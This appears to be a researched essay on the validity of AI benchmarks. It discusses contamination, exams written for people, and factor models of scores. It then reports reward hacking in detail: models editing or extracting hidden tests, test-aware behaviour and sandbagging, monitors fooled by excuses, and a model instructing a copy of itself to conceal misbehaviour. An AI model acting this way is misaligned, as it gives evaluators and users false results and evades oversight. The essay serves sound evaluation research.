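Contamination is easy to confuse with an older problem, shortcuts in the wording of the tasks. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues reported that programs could often tell whether one sentence followed from another without seeing the first sentence, because the people who wrote the second ones had left verbal cues. Those programs had not seen the answers in advance, and testing them on new tasks with the same cues would not have revealed the shortcut. The specific findings are mostly outdated because current systems are far stronger, but designers still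 need to test for both problems.

Designers can discourage contamination by adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark's files and leave them out of training. It works only if developers look for it and nobody copies the tasks without it. Password protection, newly written tasks and tasks that a program generates for each test give more protection. Even then, developers may choose training methods because they raise scores on a popular benchmark, and after enough rounds of selection the methods suit that benchmark better than they suit the capability it is meant to measure.

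Keeping the tasks secret is the strongest protection, but it makes errors harder for outsiders to find. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, which may help explain why so many errors survived. Secrecy also requires trust in whoever holds the tasks. Branford and Kraft (2026) recount in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI helped to fund FrontierMath, that OpenAI and the benchmark's developer kept this quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but it is a good reason to want an independent custodian.

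*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish each task with every system's response and score, because an overall score can't reveal a faulty question or a suspicious pattern of answers. Its own collection holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 tasks. The paper describes the contamination risk as manageable, but publishing tasks still in use would help the next system, which could train on them, as much as it would help auditors. One compromise would be to give auditors private access while the tasks are in use and publish everything when they are retired.

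### Exams made for people

Developers often report that an AI system has passed an exam written for people, such as a professional licensing exam. Readers find the score easy to understand because they know from experience what people who pass can usually do. Someone who passes a law exam, for example, has normally also learned to find a case, follow a conversation and notice when a client's story is inconsistent. The examiners needn't test these skills if people who pass usually have them. But a language model may pass and lack some of them, so the exam covers less of the construct for the model than for a person.

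Researchers can study whether questions work alike for pupils and language models by comparing which ones each finds hard. This matters to test makers, who would like to try out new questions on models instead of pupils. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews the results so far. Models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, ten models systematically underestimated how hard the questions were. A model's exam score therefore has some meaning, but a model can reach a similar total to a pupil's while getting different questions right and wrong.

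The case for designing tests specifically for models is weaker for questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that personality questionnaires made for people don't measure the same qualities in language models, even when the models answer very consistently. It offers a questionnaire designed for models from the start, but the models' descriptions of themselves still didn't match their behaviour.

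A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by making a narrower claim. The claim "This system answers 90% of such questions correctly" can be true whether or not the system answers them as a person would. The comparison with people matters when someone infers from the score that the system can do the job.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces that inference for legal research from answers on a benchmark to the output of a product built on the model, then to the work after a lawyer has reviewed it, and finally to the consequences for clients. Each step may be supported by a good study, but the studies may cover different systems or conditions. A benchmark might supply the legal texts, while the product has to find them. Lawyers in a trial who expect mistakes may check more carefully than busy lawyers who have come to trust the product. Some companies advertised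 that the way they had built their legal research tools kept them free of invented content, but an independent evaluation later found such content in the answers to more than 17% of queries. The remedy is to test each step, as Kane recommends for the statistics exam, and to begin each study with the kind of system and conditions that the previous one ended with.

### What factor models of benchmark scores can show

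Researchers can apply factor models to the scores of many systems on many benchmarks to estimate how many capabilities the benchmarks measure. One factor usually explains most of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, well above the 40 to 60% that general intelligence typically explains in people, but it used only 19 models and five benchmarks. With 19 unrelated models, a correlation of 0.50 between two benchmarks has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.78, so another 19 models could produce quite different correlations.

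A dominant factor need not be a general ability. Vocabulary and running speed both improve with age among children aged five to fifteen, so a factor analysis of their scores on the two would show a strong common factor. Similarly, newer and larger AI systems tend to do better at nearly everything. If release date explained half of the variance in each of two benchmarks, and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, their scores would still correlate at 0.50.

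Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on a public leaderboard was largely a proxy for model size. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities and measurement error influence scores. After accounting for complexity, it fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods based on size and performance trends.

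Louis Yiven Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) studied newer systems and used release date in place of size, which most developers keep secret. The data covered 421 configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between systems on that factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points. The factor reflects real improvement, since later systems are better, but much of the variance the benchmarks share reflects when the systems were released.

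The study also examined whether the four professional benchmarks measure something the other eight don't, and two reasonable tests gave conflicting results. The professional benchmarks did not form a separate factor. But with the linear methods that worked best, three factors predicted a system's score on a professional benchmark slightly better than one factor did. With methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted better. Three factors also improved the predictions for the other eight benchmarks. Most likely, the twelve benchmarks measure more than one thing, but professional work isn't a distinct one of them.

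Larger samples of individual questions can reveal more structure. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses 5,055 models on 858 questions and finds several factors, including quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions, but the data were insufficient to determine which of the leading models was best on each factor.

Many models are closely related, so their number can overstate how much evidence they provide. In Zhu's data, one underlying model may appear several times with different settings for how much it reasons before answering. Developers also build new models by modifying existing ones. Fifty versions of one model provide far less evidence about how capabilities correlate than fifty independently built systems would. A benchmark designer should therefore check whether the factors reappear when all models from one family are left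 out.

Factor models describe how scores vary across the systems in the sample, not how any one system works. If two skills rose together only because developers trained for both, the next system could improve in one without the other. Unlike teachers, developers can test this directly by training two identical copies of a model, one on mathematics and the other on, say, legal texts, to see which benchmark scores change. If training on mathematics raises the score on a "reasoning" benchmark only on questions that contain numbers, the benchmark should have a narrower name.

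## Evaluating AI systems that are trained to score well

Zhu and colleagues exposed a flaw in τ-bench because they thought to test an agent that did nothing. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve many AI systems, can uncover such flaws without anyone thinking of them. The system attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever the system did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader mistakenly gives a worthless attempt full marks, training makes that kind of attempt more likely too.

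In an invented example, a system solves 30% of a set of hard programming tasks when it works on them properly. The grader's one flaw is that it gives full marks to any program that prints "all tests passed". At first, the system uses this flaw in one attempt out of 1,000. The example assumes that proper attempts get no better and that each round of training multiplies the odds of using the flaw by 1/0.30, the ratio of the flaw's 100% success rate to the 30% rate for proper attempts.

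| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the flaw | Pass rate according to the grader | Tasks really solved | Failed attempts that the grader passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 11% | 38% | 27% | 15% |
| 8 | 94% | 96% | 2% | 96% |

The grader is the same program throughout. Before training, it passed about one failed attempt in 700, and an examiner who checked it then would probably have called it excellent. Using that error rate to correct the later scores, as one can for a fixed grader, would give an estimated success rate of 96% after the eighth round, when the true rate was 2%.

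Real training is more complicated, and proper attempts usually improve too, which reduces the flaw's advantage. If the system could already solve 95% of the tasks, each round would multiply the odds by only 1.05. Grader errors therefore matter most on hard tasks, where developers are most eager to see progress.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score by means its designers did not intend. The problem is older than language models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts a case from 1998, when a program searched by trial and selection for a good way to land an aircraft in a simulator. It arrived at a force too large for the simulator to store. The number turned into zero, so the landing got a perfect score.

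Selection for high scores was enough to produce that program's behavior, without any plan to deceive. Goodhart's law describes the same effect in central banks and schools, but students sit an exam once a year, while a system in training can make a huge number of attempts. A system rewarded for passing tests during training may also exploit a flaw in a new evaluation, even if the results aren't used to train it.

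### Three estimates for one model

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model. METR usually reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In this evaluation, it counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task forbade. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

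The result depends on what one does with those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's longest tasks take people about a day, so a figure of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, is mostly extrapolation.

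More data would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which row to use, because each row measures a different construct. A customer who pays for working software gains nothing from a program that only fools the tests. If the score is meant to show how much work the model will do within the rules, cheating has to count as failure. A security team, however, may want to know whether the model could break out of a restricted environment. Finding an exploit is part of that ability, so at least some of these runs are successes for that team.

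None of the three figures for Sol measures what it could do if no exploits were available. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It solves the task properly four times, fails twice and exploits a bug four times. Its success rate is 40% if the exploits count as failures, 67% if they are left out and 80% if they count as successes. If the evaluators fixed the bug and repeated those four attempts, the model might solve all of them or none, so its success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The 67% figure is a good estimate only if the model would do as well in those four attempts as in the other six, which is doubtful if it tends to use exploits when it is stuck. In Sol's case, leaving out the runs with exploits also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

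All three figures also depend on METR detecting the cheating. Any exploit it missed counts as a success in every row, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models. Transformer reports that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's text under a confidentiality agreement, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

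### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

A system can also pass every test without exploiting anything and still produce work that the project's maintainers would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is about this problem. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, which maintainers can merge into the main version or turn down. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. METR didn't tell them who had written each change.

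To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. About half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

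Dividing by 0.68 is fair if maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code. If they recognised some of the old human changes already in their projects, the 68% is too high and the adjusted scores for AI are too low. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject everything that failed the tests. In a small check, it found an exception in only one of 27 tasks, but OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found overly strict tests in many of the hardest tasks. OpenAI explains that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. If the tests rejected many good fixes, the gap is smaller than METR's figure.

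The maintainers' reasons ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or did not fix the original fault. The tests don't cover some of these problems, so the scores have construct underrepresentation. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests, but about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length.

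The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise a change after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Later models may also do better, since the newest of the five, Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025. The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best of their time.

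METR's *Research Update* (2025) was an earlier, smaller comparison that involved larger code changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed hidden tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but none of the 15 submissions that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests would have needed an estimated 26 minutes of work each, mostly because they lacked documentation or adequate tests of their own. METR warns that developers who push such scores up may get more reward hacking without a matching gain in usefulness. A teacher who earns a bonus for students' scores on a basic skills test has the same incentive to neglect what the test leaves out.

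### Tests that no correct program can pass

Evaluators can measure reward hacking directly by setting tasks that a model can pass only by violating the instructions. Zhong and colleagues took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. In a second version of each task, they kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it, so no consistent program could pass both.

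The researchers told the models not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. A model that passes has therefore broken its instructions. This is a form of audit item, but the warning sign here is a high score, whereas in schools it is a low one.

GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On self-contained programming problems with one altered test, it passed only 2.9%. Some models passed by editing the tests. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory comparisons both came out true. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once counted how often the test called its function and returned a different answer the second time. Stronger models generally passed more often, but two newer Claude models passed less often than Sonnet 3.7.

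One of the wordings that the researchers tried told models to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests. A programmer given those instructions could reasonably follow the tests when the two disagreed. But when the researchers removed the demand to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, still passed more than 85% of the self-contained problems with contradictory tests.

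The rates don't measure how many of a model's passes on ordinary tasks are fake. An impossible task has no proper solution, and the researchers also let the models see and edit the test files and submit several times. The 54% is how often GPT-5 broke the instructions under these conditions. To estimate how often it does so on ordinary tasks, someone has to inspect its passes on them.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

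ImpossibleBench measures what models tend to do, while METR's time horizon mainly measures what they can do. Psychologists who study work make the same distinction. In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' speed on ordinary shifts, which they called typical performance, with their speed in a short test when they were trying their best, which they called maximum performance. The two were only weakly related, so a manager could not tell from the test who would be quick on an ordinary shift.

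In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson list three conditions for maximum performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the task is short enough for them to keep up the effort. Nearly everyone then tries hard, so differences in performance come mostly from ability. Klehe and Anderson tested this with 138 students who spent an hour and a half looking up hardware prices online, a task so dull that several others had left early. Under maximum-performance conditions, the students put in more effort, and their results depended more on knowledge and skill and less on how hard they worked.

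An AI system's results depend on the test conditions, such as the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts. A claim about a dangerous capability concerns maximum performance. One genuine success shows that the system can do the task, while a hundred failures may only mean that the evaluators gave it poor instructions. A claim that a company can rely on the system concerns typical performance, so evaluators need to measure its success rate in conditions like those in which the company will use it. Typical behaviour is often worse than a capability score suggests. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) concludes that agents faced with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them.

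Both kinds of claim become harder to support when a system recognises from cues that it is being tested. METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks the rules in 1% of the sessions it treats as tests and 10% of the others. If it treats 90% of the evaluators' sessions as tests but only 5% of ordinary ones, the evaluators will measure a rate of 1.9%, while users will experience nearly 10%. Running more sessions would only make the evaluators' 1.9% estimate more precise.

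The difference could also go the other way, if a model chases the score when it sees signs of a test. Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way outside it, but evaluators can't establish that from the tests alone. Recognition can also undermine a measure of maximum performance, because a model might score below its ability when a high score would lead to restrictions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), using an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely.

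### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to state the intent in the instructions. On the self-contained problems with contradictory tests, the strictest wording that Zhong and colleagues tried cut GPT-5's rate of violations from 92% to 1%, but o3 still broke the instructions in 33% of cases. On the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. The researchers then let models submit a phrase to flag a faulty task for a person. This reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

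Better instructions also change what the score measures. If evaluators add a paragraph about faulty tests, the score measures how the model behaves with that paragraph, which most users will never write. The result applies to ordinary use only if the developer builds the same instructions, and the same way out of a faulty test, into the product.

Evaluators can also withhold some tests. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut successful violations to nearly zero, but models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes. Giving models read-only access to the tests avoided most of this loss, but models could still write code that recognised a particular test. Hiding tests only works if models can't find out about them, and Sol extracted information about some of METR's hidden tests. Hiding tests also doesn't make up for what they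 leave out. In METR's 2025 comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never saw the tests, and its code still wasn't ready to merge.

Process review checks how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. But Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of violations on the self-contained problems and only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted Claude Opus 4.1's explanation that its code preserved "backward compatibility", when the code did the opposite of what the task asked. If 30 out of 100 passes are violations, and a monitor catches 60% of them with no false positives, then 12 of the remaining 82 passes, or about 15%, are still violations.

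Human judgement of the whole result covers more of the construct than any set of tests, but the maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted. People have to check a fresh sample of passing results for each new system, because it may exploit errors that the last one didn't.

Evidence from real use comes closest to what most people want to know. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies. After the companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more code, but the rate at which they completed planned tasks did not change significantly. Proposed changes took 49% longer to review, and the share that reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled. A system's coding score would not have predicted this. But these results also depend on the companies themselves, including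 how many reviewers they had, so they don't show how good the agents were. Such evidence also arrives long after companies have to decide whether to adopt the agents.

Controlled experiments could separate the effect of AI from other changes, but they have become harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that its trial design gives an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up developers. Some developers declined to take part, or left out the work they expected AI to speed up most, so the trial probably understated the benefit. Others ran several agents on different tasks at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret.

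### Does every remedy become a new target?

A sceptic can object that these checks, like the tests they were meant to repair, will stop measuring the intended work once systems are trained to pass them. This has already begun with human judgement. Dr. Web's *Schreibt KI wirklich guten Code?* describes FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin. More than 20 maintainers helped turn their reasons for rejecting a change into fixed criteria. By Cognition's own figures, the best model met them on only 13.4% of the hardest tasks. Developers can now try to raise that score, and they may do so with changes that meet the written criteria but that a maintainer would still reject.

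If developers monitor a system's reasoning and penalise it for mentioning an exploit, the system may stop using the exploit or may only stop mentioning it. METR says that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer visible faults, because they may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

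The objection is right that no check stays reliable indefinitely once its results feed back into training, but developers can keep some checks out of training. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure to hide things there. Developers also have to be careful when choosing between versions of a model, because if they train ten and release the one that raises the fewest alarms, they may have picked the one best at avoiding alarms.

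Whether training for a test produces a useful system also depends on what the test rewards. A system trained to print "all tests passed" is useless, but one trained until it satisfied everything maintainers look for would write code they could use. FrontierCode can therefore improve on simple tests even if developers train for it.

Using several checks together makes exploits harder to hide, because a monitor or a maintainer may catch one that passes the tests. If three checks each missed 40% of exploits independently, about 6% would get past all of them. In practice, the checks will share some weaknesses. A plausible excuse like "backward compatibility" might get past a hurried maintainer as easily as it got past the monitor.

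Evaluators who see fewer violations in a new model still need to find out whether it commits fewer or hides more. They can check that a monitor still catches violations by mixing known ones into the material it reviews. They can also write impossible tasks that no developer has seen. These steps test the monitor and the model's behaviour in evaluations, but not whether training taught the model to avoid being caught. METR thinks that an ordinary evaluation before release can't determine this, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
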